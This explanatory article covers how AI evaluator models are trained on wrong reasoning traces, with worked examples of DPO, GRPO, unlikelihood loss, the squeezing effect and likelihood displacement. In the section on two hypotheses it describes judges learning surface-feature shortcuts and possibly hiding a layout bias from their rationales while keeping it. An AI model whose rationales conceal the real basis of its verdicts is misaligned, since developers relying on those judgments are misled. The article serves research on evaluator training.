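# Training AI evaluators on wrong reasoning: what the penalty teaches and what it removes

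## What is a negative reasoning example, and how is an evaluator trained on one?

An AI evaluator is a model that scores, ranks or compares answers, mostly written by other AI models. Developers use evaluators to choose the best of several answers, to grade models on benchmarks, and to supply the reward signal when they train a new model. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveys this practice, commonly called "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM is a large language model), and lists helpfulness, safety, reliability, relevance and logic among the qualities that evaluators assess.

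A negative example is any output that training makes less likely. Many evaluators write out their reasons before they decide, so in this field a negative example is usually a reasoning trace, the written steps that lead to an answer or a decision, with a wrong ending. Developers often pair it with a trace that ended in the right decision. Training minimises a loss that falls as the right trace becomes more probable relative to the wrong one. Evaluators often decide better after such training, but it is much less clear whether they reason better or have merely stopped producing the kind of sentence that used to come before a wrong decision.

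### Three kinds of evaluator

The conventional evaluator is a language model with a scoring head, a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a text into a single number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual loss for a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question as −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where r is the model's score for an answer and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training on this loss raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. This evaluator writes nothing, so the negative example is just the worse answer. A similar evaluator, the outcome reward model, predicts whether a solution is correct. *V-STaR* (2024) describes sampling several solutions to each training problem, marking each as correct or incorrect, training the model to predict the mark,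 and keeping the highest-scoring candidate at test time.

A verifier, an evaluator that gives one solution a score, can also work without the extra layer by using the probability that the model assigns to the solution's text. For example, *Generative Verifiers* (2024) trained a model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, then scored new solutions by their log-probability. A solution that resembles the correct ones should be more probable.

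A judge writes a rationale, meaning its reasons, and then a verdict, such as "answer B is better". The rationale and the verdict can each be right or wrong. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a judge called Con-J, which returns a short structured record with one field for the rationale and another for the better answer.

### How a model assigns probability to a text

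*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In the book's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and smaller probabilities to other words. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

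The network does not output these probabilities directly. It outputs one raw number per token, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities, a step that Calvin University's *Logits in Causal Language Models* has students carry out by hand:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a judge has written "so the better answer is" and the next token can only be A, with a logit of 2, or B, with a logit of 1. Softmax gives A a probability of 0.73 and B a probability of 0.27. Because the probabilities always add up to one, lowering B's probability must raise the total probability of the other tokens by the same amount.

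The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π_θ is the model with its current parameters θ, x is the prompt and y is the text. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. For example, nineteen tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a text with a probability of 0.135. Training therefore uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (here about −2.0).

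### Two judgments of one sum

Take a small problem. A shop has 3 boxes of 24 pencils and 15 loose pencils; how many pencils does it have?

- Answer A: 3 × 24 = 72, and 72 + 15 = 87.
- Answer B: Step 1: 3 × 24 = 62. Step 2: 62 + 15 = 77. Total: 77 pencils.

Answer B has the nicer layout and a slip in its multiplication. Now suppose that a judge, asked twice, produces two different judgments:

- Right judgment: "Answer B sets out its steps clearly, but its first step is wrong, so the better answer is A."
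- Wrong judgment: "Answer B sets out its steps clearly, and its first step is tidy, so the better answer is B."

The two judgments share sixteen of their nineteen words. They differ in "but" versus "and", "wrong" versus "tidy", and the final letter.

Developers sort such judgments by outcome labels, which mark a judgment right or wrong by its final answer or verdict alone, whatever the steps. The developer starts from a dataset in which people (or a checkable answer) have decided which of two answers is better, samples several judgments of each pair, and labels a judgment positive if its verdict matches. Ye and colleagues drew eight judgments per prompt from the model they then trained, and built up to four pairs of judgments from them. The baseline judges in *J4R* (2025) learned from 20 judgments per prompt by a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with each correct judgment paired with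 an incorrect one. Examples sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy, and others are off-policy. Lambert notes that people who work on preference training use "on-policy" loosely, and count samples from the model as it was before this stage of training.

When all the samples agreed, leaving no opposing judgments to pair, Ye and colleagues gave the model a hint about which answer was better, once truthfully and once falsely, and asked for a judgment that matched the hint. The negative example then argues for a conclusion the model was given, so it may look quite different from a mistake the judge would make unprompted.

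Negative examples also include judgments rejected for something other than bad reasoning. Con-J's include judgments that never state a preference. *JURIST* (2026), which trains judges of computer code, describes a version that rejects judgments with formatting errors, such as a malformed final line, just as it rejects wrong selections.

Outcome labels can put good reasoning among the negative examples and poor reasoning among the positive ones. If the judge in the pencil example finds the slip but then names the wrong letter, its correct diagnosis becomes part of a negative example. If it writes "Answer A is shorter, so the better answer is A", that becomes a positive example. Ye and colleagues report a real case of a right verdict with poor reasons, which an outcome label would mark as right. One of two answers about soldiers building a 2,000-metre line contained a miscalculation. Con-J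 chose the correct answer, but its rationale compared how the answers were expressed, called both of them accurate or correct, and never mentioned the error.

### What each training method does to the wrong judgment

Write J⁺ for the right judgment, J⁻ for the wrong one, and x for the prompt that holds the problem and both answers.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on J⁺ alone. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

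$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(J^+ \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(J^+_t \mid x, J^+_{<t})$$

This loss does not include the wrong judgment, whose probability can easily rise too because it shares most of its words with J⁺. Ye and colleagues use this point to argue that SFT is not enough for judges. A sentence like "answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" can be correct for one pair of answers and wrong for another, and imitation mostly teaches the model to write the sentence rather than to recognize when it is correct.

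To act on J⁻, the loss has to contain it. The bluntest way is the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), which lowers the probability p of a chosen wrong token. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, instead works on the difference between the two outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(J^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(J^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(J^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(J^- \mid x)}\right)$$

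The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before DPO begins. Each ratio measures how much training has changed the probability of a judgment. The number β scales the terms in the bracket. It comes from an underlying objective, where it sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model; *J4R* used 0.1. At the start both ratios equal one, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training then raises the log-likelihood of J⁺ by 2 and lowers that of J⁻ by 3, the bracket becomes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the loss drops to 0.474.

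DPO pushes the wrong judgment down and the right one up with equal weight, and Rafailov and colleagues show that this weight shrinks once the model orders the pair correctly by a wide gap. They found that the language model could degenerate without this shrinking. However, the loss depends only on the gap, so it would also be 0.474 if J⁺ had fallen by 1 and J⁻ by 6. Researchers call such a fall in the preferred output likelihood displacement.

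Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, needs no fixed pairs. It is a form of reinforcement learning: the model samples a group of judgments for one prompt, each receives a reward r_i, and the method computes how far each stands above or below the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

This number is the advantage, and every token in judgment i gets the same one. For a judge, the reward is typically 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. Suppose six of eight judgments correctly pick answer A. The mean reward is 0.75, so each right judgment gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. GRPO therefore makes wrong judgments less likely, and its effect on each one is strongest when they are rare in the group. A clipping rule limits the size of each update, and a penalty keeps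 the model near a reference model. If all eight judgments agree, the advantages carry no information. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains a model on mathematics, keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect sample.

Li and colleagues called SFT the most widely used way to train judges. Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone has since become the dominant approach, according to Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*. They say its main weakness is that one number, fixed by the last token, gives credit or blame to the whole trace, so the place where the judge chose its criterion gets no credit of its own. In the pencil example, "tidy" and "the" receive the same advantage.

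### Two hypotheses about what the contrast teaches

Sound judgment here means basing a verdict on the facts that make it right, and changing the verdict when those facts change. The optimistic hypothesis is that evaluators learn this from the contrast between right and wrong judgments.

The mathematics gives this some support. The first seven words of the two pencil judgments are identical and follow the same prompt, so their contributions to the DPO update cancel exactly, and learning starts at the word where the judgments diverge. Across thousands of pairs on different problems, accidental differences should also average out, since words like "but" and "and" will appear in both right and wrong judgments. The evaluator should then learn whatever the right judgments have in common and the wrong ones lack, and the obvious candidate is checking the multiplication.

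There is a further argument from the order of writing. A judge writes its rationale r before its verdict v, so the probability of a verdict is a sum over the rationales that could lead to it:

$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(v \mid r, x)$$

Suppose an evaluator reaches the right verdict 95% of the time when it identifies the error in its rationale, and 50% of the time when it praises the layout instead. If training rewards correct verdicts, rationales that identify the error receive almost twice as much reward on average, so they become more common without anyone having to label the reasoning.

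The pessimistic hypothesis is that the contrast teaches the judge whatever surface feature separates right reasoning from wrong. A surface feature is a property such as length, format or stock phrasing, which a writer can change without changing whether the reasoning is right. The loss has no term for relevance, so learning any feature that predicts the label will reduce the loss. A judge could lower its loss on the pencil pair by never writing "tidy" again. If the mistaken answers in the training data mostly came with numbered steps, a judge could do well by marking down answers with numbered steps. It could even keep favouring neat layouts but stop mentioning them in its rationales, in which case training would have hidden the bias without removing it.

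Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, put the core of this worry into one line. The expected reward from outcome labels equals the average probability of the correct verdict:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{out}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_\theta(v^* \mid x)\big]$$

The reward does not depend on the rationale. Two judges with the same verdict probabilities earn the same reward, even if one always checks the arithmetic and the other always writes nonsense before giving the correct letter. But this doesn't determine how a judge will reason after training. If checking the arithmetic is the easiest way for a model to get verdicts right, a verdict-only reward will still favour checking.

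The two hypotheses disagree about whether, in the data developers actually use, sound reasons predict the label better than superficial features do and are about as easy to learn. The answer could vary by subject, such as mathematics or creative writing, and by model. A single training run could also teach an evaluator to use both sound reasons and superficial features.

### Observations that separate them

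| What to observe after training | If the contrast teaches sound judgment | If it teaches a surface feature |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | Rises | Rises on data like the training data |
| Correctness of the reasons | Rises along with accuracy | Lags behind accuracy or stays flat |
| Rationale-verdict agreement | Stays high or improves | Can fall, as verdicts improve by a route the reasons do not show |
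| Verdicts when surface features change | Stay the same | Shift with the surface |
| Performance on new kinds of task | Much of the gain carries over | The gain fades where the feature stops predicting the label |

Verdict accuracy is what most papers report first, and on familiar data it can hardly tell the hypotheses apart, because both predict a gain.

Measuring whether reasons are correct takes more work. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score each rationale from 1 to 5. Another measure is rationale recall, the share of human experts' reasons that the judge's rationale also gives. Without using human reasons, Sun and colleagues break a rationale into single claims, check each claim against the evidence it cites, and score a conclusion no higher than its weakest premise. All of these measures grade the written text, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a good rationale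 does not establish how the model reached its decision.

Rationale-verdict agreement is separate from accuracy, since false reasons can support a false verdict. GPT-4o scored this agreement from 1 to 3 for Con-J. The judgment about the soldiers got the lowest score because its rationale did not favour the answer it then chose.

Some tests change a surface feature that should not affect the verdict. The simplest swaps the order of the two answers, and strict scoring counts a verdict only if it is correct in both orders. Ye and colleagues planted a bias by rewriting the better training answers in one style and the worse ones in another, then tested the judge with the styles exchanged. Other tests change a fact and leave the surface alone. Sun and colleagues made small edits to one answer so that an important point about it changed, then counted how often the assessment in the judge's rationale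 changed accordingly and how often the rationale repeated a claim that was no longer true. In the pencil example, this would mean correcting 62 to 72 and 77 to 87 in answer B while keeping its numbered steps. A judge that still criticized the first step would be repeating a criticism without checking it against the answer.

Testing a judge on new tasks is the broadest check, but the results are the hardest to interpret. A judge may fail on legal questions because it learned a shortcut from arithmetic, or because it lacks legal knowledge. A more informative test uses a task the judge can already do, but in which the suspected feature no longer predicts the right answer, such as arithmetic problems where the neatly numbered solution is correct about half the time.

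## Where does the probability go when a wrong output is penalised?

When a penalty lowers the probability of a wrong token, the lost probability goes to other tokens. The choice of loss determines how strong the penalty is, but which tokens gain depends mostly on the model's probabilities before the update. This matters for an evaluator because a token that gains may be just as wrong as the penalised one.

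### Unlikelihood training and the repetition problem

The unlikelihood loss comes from work on repetitive text. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) trained a 16-layer language model on over 100 million words of Wikipedia and had it continue passages by always taking the most probable next word (greedy decoding). The model got stuck in loops. For example, after a sentence about the languages in a song, it soon wrote "Portuguese" over and over. On average, 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text.

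They blamed the training objective. Ordinary training raises the probability of the true next word, but it puts no special pressure on a wrong word that sits at the top of the list. Their remedy adds a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

Here x_t is the true next word, α sets the strength of the penalty, and C_t is a set of "negative candidates", which are the words that have already appeared in the passage, except the true next word. Nobody has to label them.

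This token-level loss acts on human-written passages, but the loops appear in the model's own writing. The sequence-level version therefore has the model continue a 50-word opening by 100 words and penalises each word that belongs to a repeated sequence. Welleck and colleagues used it for a short final stage of 1,500 updates, about half of which were ordinary token-level updates.

With greedy decoding, the share of duplicate four-word sequences fell from 44.2% to 28.3% with the token-level loss, to 13.7% with the sequence-level loss alone, and to 5.8% with both. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among (lower is better), changed little, from 25.6 to 26.9, 25.4 and 26.7 respectively. The paper's headline 97% reduction compares greedy decoding before training with a different decoding method after it, whereas the reduction is 87% when greedy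 decoding is used both times.

In a side experiment, Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the words in the model's continuations, whether or not they repeated anything, and duplicates on the validation set still fell from 42.9% to 25.3%. Penalising a random 90% did not help with greedy decoding. Some of the benefit seems to come from making the model's confident outputs less likely, whatever they are. An improvement after a penalty is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned what was wrong with the penalised text.

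### From repetition to contradiction

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) made the early attempt closest to penalising bad reasoning, in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. They took pairs of dialogue sentences that people had labelled entailing, neutral or contradictory. They trained a chatbot normally on the entailing and neutral pairs, and applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of the contradictory replies.

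Before training with the penalty, the chatbot gave contradictory replies a perplexity of 12.5 and neutral ones 36.7. Lower perplexity means higher likelihood, so it rated contradictions as much more likely, probably because a contradiction reuses so many words of the sentence it contradicts. It gave a neutral reply lower perplexity than a contradictory one only 18% of the time. After training, it did so 78% of the time, and the perplexity of contradictions rose to 248.9. Coherent replies also lost some likelihood, with the perplexity of one group of entailing replies rising from 17.5 to 26.6. In a second test with whole dialogues, however, coherent replies became slightly more likely.

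In one of their examples, training made a reply's probability depend on what came before it, so the penalty did more than suppress a phrase. The perplexity of "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9 after a speaker who does not like running, and fell from 26.2 to 3.1 after one who does. This is a chosen example, and the test pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the model may have learned some narrower rule about likes and dislikes. The tests also score ready-made sentences, so they don't show what the chatbot would write in place of a contradiction.

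Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) argued in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* that negative examples can be hard to construct, for instance when the target is a toxicity score from an outside classifier. They added reinforcement learning to unlikelihood training, with a reward for non-repetitive text. *The CRINGE Loss* (2022) proposed another loss for unwanted language and compared it with unlikelihood. DPO and GRPO are now used for most learning from wrong outputs. Work on reasoning still sometimes starts from the unlikelihood loss, and its mathematics is useful to compare with the penalties in the newer methods.

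### How hard each penalty pushes

Let y be the penalised token, p its probability, and p_i the probability of any other token i. Training changes the logits, the raw scores that softmax converts into probabilities. The rate of change of p is p(1 − p) with respect to y's own logit and −p·p_i with respect to token i's logit.

The unlikelihood loss −log(1 − p) changes with p at the rate 1/(1 − p). Multiplying the rates and moving against the gradient gives the push on each logit, in units of the learning rate:

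$$\Delta z_y = -p, \qquad \Delta z_i = +\,p \cdot \frac{p_i}{1-p}$$

The other common penalty minimises log p itself. DPO applies it to the rejected output and GRPO to outputs with a negative advantage, each with its own weight. Its rate of change is 1/p, so the pushes become:

$$\Delta z_y = -(1-p), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\,p_i$$

In the wrong judgment of the pencil problem, the judge has written "and its first step is". Suppose the next word can be "clear" with probability 0.5, "tidy" with 0.3 or "wrong" with 0.2. Suppose also that training penalises "tidy" and lowers its probability to 0.01, and that the other two words share the rest in the same proportion as before.

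| | "clear" | "tidy" (penalised) | "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability, "tidy" fairly likely** | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Push from unlikelihood | +0.21 | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Push from log penalty | +0.50 | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| **Probability, "tidy" rare** | 0.707 | 0.010 | 0.283 |
| Push from unlikelihood | +0.007 | −0.010 | +0.003 |
| Push from log penalty | +0.71 | −0.99 | +0.28 |

When p, the probability of "tidy", is small, the unlikelihood push is close to zero and the log-penalty push is close to its maximum of 1. The unlikelihood push equals the log-penalty push multiplied by p/(1 − p), so the two always point in the same direction and are equally strong when p is one half.

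Unlikelihood also has a problem with tokens the model is almost sure of. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a model to move away from a deliberately flawed version of its reasoning, notes that flawed reasoning consists largely of ordinary grammatical words, and that the unlikelihood gradient is greatest on confident, trivial tokens such as punctuation. In a wrong judgment, the push is therefore hardest on words like "its" and "is". *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) traces unlikelihood's instability to the factor p/(1 − p) in the push on the other tokens, where p is the probability of the penalised token. This factor grows without limit as p approaches 1, but the other tokens share only 1 − p of the probability, so the pushes on them add up to exactly p, which is never more than 1. The push on the logits therefore stays bounded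 even when the loss does not. The more serious problem is that the strongest push falls on words that have nothing to do with the mistake.

### DPO's brake

DPO weakens the log penalty by multiplying the pushes on both outputs by β(1 − a), where a is the sigmoid of the bracket in the DPO loss. At the start a is 0.5, so with β = 0.1 the weight is 0.05. In the earlier example, where training had widened the gap between the two log-likelihoods by 5, the weight drops to 0.038. It reaches a tenth of its starting value when the gap has widened by about 29, which is less extreme than it sounds because the gap is summed over all the tokens of a judgment.

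DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as training separates the two outputs, but it doesn't account for how unlikely the wrong output was before training. DPO therefore starts by pushing harder on an unlikely mistake than on a likely one. If "tidy" starts with a probability of 0.01 in both the model and the reference model, the weight is the full 0.05 and the push on its logit is 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.050. If "tidy" starts at 0.3 in both, the weight is the same but the push is only 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.035.

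Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) call such examples "easy negatives" in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, a study of models that handle both images and text. They argue that the brake is also too weak later on, for moderately easy negatives with *a* between about 0.8 and 0.99. When *a* is 0.8, the weight is still 40% of its starting value.

### The squeezing effect

Heavily penalising a token that is already unlikely achieves little and damages the rest of the model's distribution, because the probability it removes goes mainly to whichever token was already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect.

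It starts with the push +p_i. Every other logit rises, but the logit of a likely token rises more than that of an unlikely one. Softmax then rescales everything to add up to one, so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, with each token's rise weighted by its probability. For a small step of size η, this works out as

$$\Delta p_i \approx \eta \, p_i \Big( p_i + p - \sum_j p_j^2 \Big)$$

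for every token except the penalised one. The sum of squares measures how concentrated the distribution is: it is close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability, and close to 0 when thousands share it equally. A token gains if its own probability plus that of the penalised token exceeds this sum. The most likely alternative always passes the test. The others can fail it, and they fail more often when the distribution is peaked or when p is small.

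In the pencil example, one log-penalty step with a learning rate of 1 (far too large for real training, but easy to see) has these effects:

- With "tidy" at 0.30, "clear" goes from 0.50 to 0.68, "tidy" falls to 0.12, and "wrong" stays at 0.20.
- With "tidy" at 0.01, "clear" goes from 0.71 to 0.79, "tidy" falls to 0.002, and "wrong" falls from 0.28 to 0.21.

When "tidy" was rare, its probability could fall by less than 0.01, yet the probability of "clear" rose by 0.08. Nearly all of that increase came from "wrong", the correct diagnosis, which had not been penalised.

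Ren and Sutherland proved for a simple classifier that the penalised option must lose probability and the most likely alternative must gain it. They then ran a toy version with 50 classes. When all classes were about equally likely, the lost probability spread evenly. When a few classes were much more likely than the rest, penalising the most likely one moved its lost probability to the next most likely classes and left the others almost unchanged. But penalising a class with a probability of about 0.00001 sharply raised the probability of the most likely class and lowered that of every other class, including the next most likely ones.

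This is one reason off-policy negatives do more harm than on-policy ones. A judgment the judge sampled itself consists mostly of tokens it finds likely. A judgment written by another model, or by the same model after a hint about which answer to favour, can contain many tokens the judge would almost never produce in that position. Sampling from the judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that when GRPO penalises a token, the logits of the alternatives rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the top-ranked alternative gets the largest increase. *SPS* (2026) describes the same concentration on dominant tokens in reinforcement learning, which reduces diversity.

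Preference training also pushes the preferred output up. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that this fully cancels the squeeze only at the first token, where both outputs follow the same text. The same reasoning applies where the two judgments in the pencil pair first differ. DPO raises the logit of "but", lowers that of "and" by the same amount, and leaves all others unchanged. From the next word on, the two judgments follow different text, so the cancellation weakens and the squeeze builds up.

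Ren and Sutherland used DPO to train language models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from each of two public preference datasets, and tracked the likelihood of many kinds of response to the same prompts. Preferred answers, rejected answers, paraphrases of both and unrelated sentences all became less likely. (The next section covers the fall in the preferred answer's likelihood; *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing.) To find where the probability went, they took the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer and added up the log-likelihoods. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data. Any sharpening of the distribution would raise this total, so the rise alone does not show that unlikely negatives caused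 it. A better test changes how likely the negatives are and keeps the rest of the training the same.

### Making the negatives likely first

Ren and Sutherland ran that test as a proposed fix. Developers usually fine-tune the model on the preferred answers before DPO. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned it on the rejected answers as well, so that DPO would start by penalising text to which the model already gave a high probability. This weakened the squeeze. Other responses lost probability more slowly, and the total probability of the most likely tokens dropped at the start of DPO.

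They then compared a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained this way with a conventionally trained one on 1,000 test questions, using two language models as evaluators. Before DPO, the repaired model won 47% of comparisons according to both evaluators, so learning the bad answers had made it slightly worse. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because after two passes it won only 52% according to Claude. The comparison may also understate the gain, because it excluded degenerate answers, such as endless repetition, which the repaired model produced less often. The questions came from general dialogue, and a model trained as a judge might respond differently to a period of training on wrong judgments.

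Other repairs reduce the penalty on negatives that are already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), which reproduces the squeeze in a minimal softmax model, shrinks the gradient when the target's probability is in the extreme tail. Zhang and colleagues multiply the rejected output's term in the DPO loss by a "cooling weight":

$$w_c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{\ell} - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

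Here ℓ̄ is the average log-probability per token of the rejected output, ℓ_floor is the level below which a negative counts as easy, and τ controls how gradual the change is. The weight is near 1 for negatives the model might plausibly produce and near 0 for easy ones, a distinction plain DPO doesn't make. They tested the method on a 72-billion-parameter model, averaging over five runs. On MMBench, a test of image understanding, the model scored 84.9 before further training, 86.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, 84.9 after plain DPO, and 89.6 after their method. Their method also includes a modified fine-tuning stage, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the cooling weight, though they report from further experiments that the weight was the main cause.

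### The prior chooses the replacement

All these repairs control how strongly the penalty acts and how much it disturbs other tokens, but they don't show the model what to write instead. Welleck and colleagues' token-level loss did, because it paired each penalty with the true next word. A wrong judgment comes with no such word. For example, the training data may show that writing "tidy" after "and its first step is" led to a wrong verdict, but the penalty doesn't favour either "clear" or "wrong" as the replacement.

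The model's prior, meaning the probabilities it had before the update, therefore determines where the lost probability goes. In the example with "tidy" at 0.30, nearly all of it went to "clear", so the judge still praised the layout, in a different word. If the starting probabilities of "clear" and "wrong" are swapped, the same step raises "wrong" from 0.50 to 0.68, and the judge identifies the slip. An experimenter looking only at the penalised phrase would see the same success in both cases. Ren and Sutherland point out that the most confident tokens need not form a good response, so the squeeze can reinforce a bias the model already had. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) raises a concern about valid lines of reasoning that start with a low probability, since penalties elsewhere do almost nothing to raise them. But a model that usually reasons well has a prior worth reinforcing, which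 is why training on penalties alone, as in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), is plausible.

The preferred judgment helps determine where the probability goes. It contains "wrong" after "but its first step is", and a network that treats the two contexts as similar will also raise the probability of "wrong" after "and its first step is". Ren and Sutherland found that training effects spread in this way. Paraphrases of rejected answers lost probability faster than paraphrases of preferred ones, although the model had trained on neither. But a network can also treat texts as similar because of their style. In Ren and Sutherland's fine-tuning experiments, learning any one ChatGPT response affected the model's probabilities for other ChatGPT responses as if they were very similar, however different their meanings. If the right and wrong judgments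 differ in style as well as substance, the effect may well spread to judgments with a similar style.

A second round of penalties can also correct a bad replacement. If "clear" replaces "tidy" and still leads to wrong verdicts, a method that keeps sampling from the current model will soon draw "clear" and penalise it too. In the example, one such step raises the probability of "wrong" from 0.20 to 0.28, though "tidy" also rises from 0.12 to 0.16. A fixed set of pairs cannot do this, because it contains only the mistakes that some model made before training began.

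## Why can the good example become less likely too?

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement over a whole set of training pairs. It occurs when training lowers the preference loss but the average log-likelihood of the preferred outputs also falls:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \ln \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+ \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \ln \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+ \mid x)$$

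Suppose training takes the log-likelihood of a right judgment from −10 to −14 and that of a wrong one from −12 to −30. The margin between them grows from 2 to 16. With β = 0.1 and the starting model as the reference, the DPO loss drops from 0.693 to 0.220, so training appears to have gone well, even though the right judgment has become about 55 times less likely. The margin and the loss would be the same if the right judgment had risen to −6 and the wrong one had fallen to −22.

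When both outputs become less likely, other outputs must become more likely. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the outputs that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for example because they make the same point in other words. They call it catastrophic if those outputs are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite. Any one long text already has a tiny probability, so its decline matters less than what the model writes instead.

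Some authors use the term "displacement" more loosely. *ACPO* (2026), which presents a method for models that handle images and text, reports displacement in a DPO run where the reward of the preferred answers rose early and then fell to about +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to −25. In DPO, a positive reward normally means that an answer is still more likely than under the reference model, so this run as a whole would not meet the definition above.

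### Only the gap counts

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a model that minimises the loss will still minimise it if a developer multiplies the probabilities of all the answers in the data for a prompt by the same factor. The remaining probability can go to any answers outside the data.

The objective behind DPO penalises the model for drifting from the reference model across all possible outputs. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, which applies the penalty only to outputs in the dataset. Under the weaker objective, the best model gives every output in the dataset, including the preferred ones, at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original probability. This holds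 whenever some output outside the dataset would earn at least as high a reward, which is nearly always the case when the dataset has two outputs per prompt. The proof is about ideal solutions, which a real training run may not reach.

Kim and colleagues show that, if outputs do not affect one another, a training step raises an output's probability whenever its actual win rate against its competitors is higher than the rate the model implies. In a typical dataset, a preferred answer appears once and wins once. Its win rate is 100%, higher than any rate the model could imply, so its probability should always rise. It did rise when Kim and colleagues took one step on a single pair, but many preferred answers became less likely when they took one step on a whole batch of pairs. They attribute this to updates spreading between answers with similar meanings.

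### One prompt, one token

Razin and colleagues found that displacement can occur even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-token responses. Each prompt contains a statement and asks the model whether it agrees. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the average of the largest falls in the preferred token's probability during training.

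| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space; "Yes", "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" and "Yes" after a space |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

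The size of the fall in the good answer's probability is a poor guide to the damage. The largest fall in the table was benign. Llama-3-8B almost stopped producing the exact token "Yes", but the probability went to other ways of writing the same word. Gemma-2B's fall was much smaller but did more harm, because training meant to teach it to say "No" made "yes" and "Yeah" more likely.

Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, multi-token answers, having many training examples, or the fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues' experiments show that none of these is needed to explain it. Displacement also appeared in models that had skipped the fine-tuning, and with IPO, a related preference loss. These results need not conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, who saw no displacement with a single pair, because they looked at only one step of training.

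### How a lesson about "No" can raise "Yes"

The earlier calculation of DPO's push treated each logit as free to move by itself. In a real network, logits move together. For each context the network computes a vector h, the hidden embedding, and each token i has its own vector W_i, the unembedding. The token's logit is the inner product of the two, which is large when they point the same way. On a pair of single tokens, DPO moves h in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This changes the logit of every other token i in proportion to

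$$\langle W_i,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-} \rangle$$

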